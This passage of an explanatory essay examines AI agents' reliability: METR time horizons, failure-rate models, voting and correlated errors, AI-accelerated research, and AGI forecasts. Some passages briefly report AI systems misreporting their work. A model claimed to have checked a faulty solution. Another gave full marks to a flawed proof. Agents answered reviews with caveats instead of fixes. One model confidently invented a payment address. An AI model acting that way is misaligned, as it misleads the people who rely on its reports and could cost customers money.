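Here *S* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. Success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon.

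A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that the agent can do two hours of any professional's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times were as new to the work as a contractor on the first day. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

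*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Shorter estimates were also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of five to 66 hours.

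METR then made harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. This doubling time is longer than the earlier 89 days, but the tasks have changed, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

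### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would employ an assistant who failed half the time. Marcus's definition of AGI requires humanlike reliability, and he objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability.

 

METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

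Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate them. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, with the minutes measured in human time. This is the compounding formula with minutes as steps. An agent's success then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon *T* is its half-life:

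*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon for any success rate *p* is

*T*ₚ = *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

For a 27-hour horizon, this gives 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23.5 minutes at 99%. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so each extra nine would take about one more year.

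The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts:

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | about 5 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant error rate would make them only about three times shorter. If the ratio they found still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of only about four and a half to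 seven hours.

### Does an agent's risk of failure fall as it works?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after a new analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which allows the risk of failure to change over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)ᵏ]

The scale λ sets how long the agent tends to last. When *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and when *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord found it convincing that every model's value was below 1.

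A lower *k* helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones. This table applies both models to a 27-hour horizon, assuming that *k* is still 0.6:

| Required success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The two curves give the same time horizon at 50% success, but their horizons at 99% differ by a factor of 17. METR's own curve gives a third estimate and fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", so none of these figures is reliable enough for planning work that has to be right 99 times in 100.

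It may also be a mistake to conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 73% success at one hour would fall to 28% at four hours and less than 1% at 16 hours. The mixed average falls more slowly because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones, even though its risk of failure stays constant within each task.

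Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Using METR's data, Zhao finds some evidence against a falling risk for five leading models on the older set of tasks. On the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, so the question is still open.

Zhao cites a calculation that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs an agent for one kind of task can therefore learn more by trying it several times on that task than by looking up its average.

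### Success on real work

Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have clear goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. An agent with a 27-hour half-life would complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap depends on whose completion times are used, since an employee who knows the project would finish many of METR's tasks sooner than a newcomer.

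OpenAI's figures also allow a rough test of the constant-rate model. Under that model, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, so 46% should fall to 21%, but the agents managed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which implies 5% of the longer ones, but they managed 13%. Longer tasks may be a different kind of work, so we can't tell from these figures whether the risk of failure fell during each task. But success on this work falls more slowly with length than simple compounding predicts.

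### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information.

AI agents don't always fix the problems they know about. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had AI tools review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. The study covered only two cases. The experts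 also knew that AI had written the papers, but the records of what the agents did after each review don't depend on the experts' opinions.

A model may also miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. Claude wrote that it had checked its faulty solution to Sotala's sliding puzzle, and GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a flawed proof whose final answer was correct. An outside check avoids this problem if it works in a different way. A compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the proof sounds.

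With a check like that, a model can fail most of the time and still be useful. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The check rejects the failed attempts, however silly their mistakes, so they waste only computing time. Marcus thinks tools such as code interpreters and verification explain much of the recent progress on METR's tasks. He takes this as evidence against relying on language models alone, but someone who wants the work done can use the models and tools together.

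Retrying helps much less when the failures are not independent. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving a task at every attempt, five attempts and a perfect way to check the answers would raise its chance to 97%. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so on those results no number of retries would take its success rate far past two thirds.

Outside checks have gaps too. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and software tests only cover the cases someone thought to include. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

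### A million steps without an error

Another remedy is to split a task into small steps and have several agents vote on each one. Meyerson and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The player moves one disc at a time, can use a third peg as a spare, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *d* discs the shortest solution takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. Each move is easy, but a model that averages one fatal mistake per million moves would probably fail with 20 discs.

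Their system asks each agent to work out a single move, so no agent has to keep track of a long history. Several agents answer the same question, and the system accepts the first answer to get *k* more votes than any other. Before counting votes, it discards replies that show signs of trouble. The system completed more than a million moves without an error.

The arithmetic explains why voting is so powerful. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

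1 / {1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*]ᵏ}.

With *p* = 0.99, a model working alone would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that to 99%. These numbers illustrate the method, and the experiment used different settings.

Voting lowers accuracy at any step where the model is usually wrong. If *p* is 0.4 at one step, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of the right answer there from 40% to about 17%, and one such step is enough to ruin the solution. The experiment succeeded because the Towers of Hanoi had no steps like that for this system.

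The puzzle also splits into steps of the same form. METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Somebody has to work out what the steps are before agents can vote on them, and that may be the hardest part of such work. So the experiment shows that a language model can complete a long task despite a small error rate per step, but it doesn't show how to make agents reliable at most long tasks.

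### When the voters make the same mistake

If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time, so taking the majority answer removes most of the errors. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority answer is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If every attempt fails on the same 8% of questions and the remaining errors are independent, taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 90% to about 92%.

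Using a different model for each vote doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Models that shared characteristics, such as a developer, agreed more. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at catching one another's mistakes.

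An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in a difficult multiple-choice test. Each question had ten options, yet on one of those 160 all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, which would produce the same pattern.

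Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it included weaker models, not only because the models' errors were correlated. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers could recover the right ones without outside information, but a test of simple majority voting can't establish that. Still, a user who saw most of the models agree on a wrong answer would have no way to tell that it was wrong.

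A vote among the models Opper tested on the car wash question would also have given the wrong answer by a wide margin. Asking one person whether the car needed to be at the car wash would probably have helped more than asking 50 more models.

### Which silly failures are expensive

The number of mistakes an agent makes is a poor guide to how much time they waste. In a made-up example, an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a month. Tests catch 990 of them, and each takes a minute to fix, for a total of 16.5 hours. The tests miss the other ten, and each of those takes up an eight-hour day of somebody's work. That is 80 hours, almost five times as much. Halving the number of missed mistakes would save far more time than halving the number of caught ones.

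A silly failure does little harm if people can see it, undo it and avoid it by trying again. When a misspelt name stops a program from running, for example, people can see that something is wrong and correct it, and the model will probably spell the name properly on its next attempt. Claude's invented payment address was a worse mistake, because the model gave it with no sign of doubt and a customer who sent money there might not have got it back.

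Confident errors, like the well-argued wrong answers in Akimitsu's economics test, are harder to catch because reviewers see no reason to look more closely. Shared errors do even more damage, because a second model may approve the first one's mistake and many users of the same model may act on the same wrong answer before anyone discovers it.

An absurd mistake in a conversation often does little harm, because the person reading the answer can spot it at once. But an agent may take thousands of steps that nobody reads, and the same mistake on step 400 can go unnoticed until the work is finished. Before giving an agent a long task, it is worth finding out which of its known mistakes the tests would catch, and having a person check the steps where the tests would miss them.

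## Check whether AI speeds up research despite its failures

One unnoticed mistake can ruin a long task in which every step has to be right. Research is more forgiving. A mathematician who throws away 19 bad ideas and proves a theorem with the twentieth has still proved the theorem. So someone can accept that models make silly mistakes and still argue that human-level AI may be close:

1. Research needs some right answers, and it can tolerate many wrong ones if people discard them.
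2. Where researchers can check an answer cheaply, a model's odd errors cost only time and computing.
3. A model that often fails can therefore speed up research, including research on AI.
4. Faster AI research shortens the time needed to remove the weaknesses that remain.

By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on the first three steps. The fourth is harder to test.

### When a low success rate is enough

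Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that if the goal is to make scientific breakthroughs, any success rate is transformative and a better one is a bonus. That depends on what the failures cost. If each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and the attempt is right with probability *p*, then the expected cost of one right answer is

(*a* + *v*) / *p*.

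Suppose an attempt costs $200 and is right 9% of the time. If a program can check each attempt for $10, a right answer costs about $2,300. If an expert has to spend $3,000 worth of time checking each attempt, a right answer costs about $35,600.

The check also has to be strict. If it accepts a fraction *q* of the wrong answers along with all the right ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

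*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

With the same 9% success rate, if a check lets through 1% of the wrong answers, 91% of the answers that pass are right. If it lets through 10%, only about half are right. Obvious blunders therefore harm research less than plausible mistakes, which are more likely to pass the check.

The 9% comes from OpenAI's announcement in October 2026 that its agents had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the average solution used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. For 127 of the 372, OpenAI supplied code that a proof checker can verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company released 722 manuscripts and then withdrew three, none of which had such code.

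OpenAI has not said which problems defeated its agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the failed attempts were nearly right or nonsense. Knowing this would help someone judge how reliable the model is, but it wouldn't change the value of the 372 solutions.

Reported costs can make the method look cheaper than it is. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. That figure leaves out the model's failed attempts at other problems. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If that guess is right and the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost was between $40,000 and $200,000, which is still cheap for ten results that mathematicians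 had failed to reach.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Companies announce their successes, so a list of problems that AI has solved can't show how much faster mathematics is moving. A better test starts with a list of problems chosen for another reason. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people using them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four.

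The analysis also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count may still exaggerate how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, since AI companies are especially interested in solving famous problems.

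In another October result, a model and experts divided the work. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³. After decades of failed attempts to lower either exponent, computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

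Claude discovered the algorithm. The algorithm starts from a 1982 method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and skips the operations that only help to calculate entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. They then simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, worked out further consequences and explained it for other researchers. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a widely used proof checker.

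The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, changing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, and the new method's overhead may cancel this out. The result matters because it disproves an assumption behind a large body of theory and, through known links between problems, leads to faster algorithms for many other problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved a similar partnership. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he guided the work to a promising setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, more than a person could read in a day. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release. Any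 silly mistakes Claude made along the way did not affect whether the finished proof was correct.

AI has changed everyday research too. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Saha compares the best models to a "solid and indefatigable PhD student". In an earlier test, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems.

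Other machine-checked results are less impressive. Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems through a website called Left to Solve, which soon listed 2,616 as solved. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (Tom's Guide) explains that some of the solutions were valid proofs of the wrong statement, because someone had translated the problem into Lean incorrectly. Many of the other problems were fairly minor ones from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

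### Cheap checking is not always enough

If easy checking were all that mattered, AI should have sped up every field where results are easy to check. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the pace of discovery before and after the start of the year. The clearest change was in finding software security flaws. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, had six publicly reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

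METR found no clear change in the pace of optimisation, where people compete to make a program faster or more efficient. This is surprising, because few things are easier to check than a program's speed. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions to the record, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. The chess program Stockfish was improving at about its usual rate.

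METR suggests several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, models may be worse at optimisation, or AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. The first and last reasons would mean that public records understate what the models can do.

The lack of acceleration that METR found in August was a poor guide to October, when one of its flat records fell sharply. That record is the exponent for multiplying large matrices, which researchers had lowered by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October collection lowered it to 2.25. As with 3SUM, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

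### AI research by AI

Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and a computer can check much of both. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Companies report that AI has large effects on their own work. In the July 2026 podcast *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin goes through figures from Anthropic. Claude was writing 80% of the code the company adopted, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude succeeded at about 75% of the harder open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before.

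More code does not necessarily mean more research, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the estimates in its February 2026 update suggested a speed-up, though the margins of error still included no effect. Some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed work where AI helps most.

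Both sets of results are now old, and METR has since studied a whole company. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

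METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. People still ran the research and mostly used Claude as an assistant. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes one researcher as saying the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The argument about low success rates applies here, since it doesn't matter much if several of the ten ideas come back with silly mistakes. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, with people supervising, up from almost none earlier in the year.

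Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details could help other companies speed up. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

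Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, reads the public scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, Ord estimates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. METR says the evidence it could not publish made it take the higher figure more seriously, but readers have to trust its judgement.

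Even 1.4 would be a substantial effect for systems that still make odd mistakes. But the index's benchmarks are tasks that are easy to grade. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that the index could exaggerate the real improvement for this reason, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Benchmarks can also miss real progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster even as models solved famous open problems.

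### Choosing problems, judging results and waiting

The most serious objection to the argument is that finding answers is only one part of research. Researchers also have to choose worthwhile problems, wait for experiments to finish and judge what the results mean. If AI speeds up only the search for answers, the other parts soon take up most of the time.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster. That part now takes *f*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. So

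speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, so it is 5.3 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the other 10% of the work still takes 0.1 of the original time, so the project can never be more than ten times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
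|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a system that uses language models to improve algorithms. In 2025 it made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

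The law can also reconcile some conflicting figures from Anthropic. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right, the company's overall progress would not be 12 times as fast. If overall progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Making just under half the work 12 times as fast would produce that gain.

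Silly failures can reduce the speed-up in two ways. People still have to do any easy step that the model keeps getting wrong, so AI doesn't speed up that part of the work. People may also have to check the model's work. In the example where AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up falls from 5.3 to about 3.4 if checking adds a tenth of the original project time.

### Where Amdahl's law misleads

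The fraction *f* in the formula is a share of the original working time, so *f* is not 80% just because Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. If programming used to take 30% of researchers' time and AI does 80% of that programming ten times faster, then *f* is 24% and research as a whole goes only about 1.3 times faster.

The formula can also understate how useful AI is, because it applies only if people keep doing the same work in the same way. They may reorganise their work so that less of it depends on the slow step. For example, researchers who can get plenty of code written quickly could test ideas in small experiments before running a large one. If this halved the slow 10% in the earlier example, the speed-up would rise from 5.3 to 7.1, and the upper limit would rise from 10 to 20. Researchers can also use the time saved to try more ideas, and the best of ten may be much better than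 the one they would otherwise have tried.

Many people expect computing power to be the main limit on AI research. Morris and colleagues argue that a model that is especially good at scheduling experiments and making low-level code more efficient could let researchers do more with the same chips. So a system with an odd mixture of abilities could still have a large effect if its strengths match the real bottlenecks.

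### How much of research remains slow?

In mathematics, people still choose most of the problems and decide what the answers mean. METR warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing a problem, training the model and verifying the solution. After OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter objecting to how AI companies approach the field. The letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have signed, warns that using open problems as tests could shut down lines of inquiry before they produce new techniques, questions or understanding.

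Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* develops this worry. Mathematicians learn which questions are worth asking by struggling with hard problems, and they come up with new conjectures as they do. If models solve the existing problems too quickly, good new ones could become scarce. But this is a prediction about how people will respond, and the 3SUM result is some evidence against it, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams say it opens new directions for research.

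Anthropic has some evidence on how well models choose directions in AI research. In cases where its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that it is easier to beat people when you pick their mistakes. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model proposed something better only 20% of the time. Both figures are uncertain because AI systems judged which direction was better. A 20% rate could still be valuable if researchers could quickly recognise the good suggestions, but they often can't without running an expensive experiment.

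Naam objects that forecasts rely too heavily on tidy benchmarks. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the length of work that agents could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts predicted. This suggests that AI is further from doing research without people than those forecasts implied. It is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, because people can use an unreliable agent to speed up their own work.

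Experimental sciences also have to wait for experiments to finish. A model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Defector makes the same point about physics, where only an experiment can decide between theories that are equally sound on paper. Better models could reduce the number of experiments researchers need, but waiting for the remaining ones would limit how fast these fields can move.

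AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, which makes them faster than clinical trials, but training a large model takes a long time and many scarce chips. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without research speeding up to match. He expects chips to become a tighter limit as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

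Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, that extra labour achieves little without extra computing power. Computing power could still become the limit later. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the study.

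### Would faster research remove the remaining weaknesses?

Suppose researchers working at the old pace would need ten years to fix everything that stands between present systems and human-level AI. At 1.4 times that pace they would need about seven years, and at twice the pace, five. If the pace started at twice the old one and doubled every year, they would do two years' worth of work in the first year, four in the second and the last four in the next six months, finishing in two and a half years. We can't work out from a list of today's failures which of these is closest to the truth.

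But the work gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Wiblin mentions an AI researcher who said that some PhD tasks that took a year a decade ago would take an afternoon now. Yet progress in the field had stayed roughly constant over that decade, because better tools had only made up for harder problems. Harder problems may offset some of the gains from AI too.

The speed-up may also not extend to the tasks AI still does badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If the remaining weaknesses are in tasks that are hard to grade, such as deciding which facts matter in an unfamiliar situation, doubling the speed of progress in programming might do little to fix them. Wiblin says it is still unclear how far training on checkable tasks improves performance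 on other tasks, and counts this among the biggest disagreements in forecasting AGI.

A silly failure can help us judge how fast AI will progress if we know its cause. Researchers can measure how often a system misreads a clock in a picture and train against it, so faster research should help to remove that weakness. If a failure comes from poor judgement that nobody knows how to grade, it is better evidence that progress could remain slow.

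### How forecasts changed in 2025 and 2026

During 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and podcasts about AI, explains why many people in the field became more cautious. Reasoning models had improved at mathematics and code, but not as much at messier tasks such as booking a flight. Models still did not learn on the job as a new employee does. Much of their improvement had come from running them for longer on each problem, which looked too expensive to continue.

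Research speed also played a part. In 2025 *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, revised its forecast to allow for improvements becoming harder to find. This change alone made the forecast one to two years later.

In 2026, by contrast, forecasts became shorter. By July Wiblin expected AGI about a year sooner than he had in January. The reasons included agents that had become useful earlier than expected, AI companies' fast-growing revenue, and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. Wiblin thought it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028. In March the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that forecasts of one to four years for transformative AI were consistent with existing trends.

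METR's report on Anthropic led to further changes in forecasts in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt said the report made him think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was much more likely within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, put the chance of AI companies building it within the next year at about one in three. Davidson also moved to a shorter forecast, but was less sure that progress would keep accelerating once AI had automated the research.

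These forecasts don't all concern the same event. Metaculus asked about AGI, Wiblin's 2028 date is for automated AI research, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris discussed superintelligence. The people quoted also follow AI safety closely and influence one another. 80,000 Hours warns that opinion in the field tends to overshoot in both directions. But specific forecasts have recently been too cautious. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters expected a proof in 2035.

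Forecasters have mostly changed their minds because of missing abilities and the speed of research, and have seldom cited individual silly failures. Even Marcus and LeCun had shortened their estimates from decades to about ten years by 2025. Wiblin's main reason in July for expecting AGI later was that models were still poor at messy, real-world work. As evidence, Wiblin described a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. Forecasters take such mistakes seriously when they seem to reflect a wider difficulty with running things.

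## Check whether AI can take over paid work despite its failures

AI can speed up research while people keep doing the parts it does badly. Taking over a whole job is harder, because nobody is left to do those parts. Whether a model's silly mistakes keep a worker from being replaced therefore depends on which parts of the job the mistakes affect and who would notice them.

### Why a job is harder to take over than a task

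A small firm's bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the figures to the owner. Occasionally, the bookkeeper notices that a regular supplier's invoice lists a new bank account, and phones the supplier before paying. A model could enter invoices faster and more accurately than any person but still pay a fraudster because it missed the changed account.

Trials tend to miss tasks like this because the tasks are rare. If a suspicious invoice arrives on one working day in 200, a trial of 20 working days has about a 10% chance of including one. A model that would pay every fraudster would therefore go undetected in about nine trials in ten.

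Someone also has to be accountable for the work. An owner can dismiss a careless bookkeeper or sue an accountant, but a model has no job or savings to lose. The owner remains responsible to the tax office and must either check the model's work or accept the risk of undetected errors. A better model also doesn't remove any legal requirement for a qualified person's signature.

### When the quality of the parts multiplies

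In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although its other parts had worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. Instead of adding up how well people do each task, the O-ring model multiplies:

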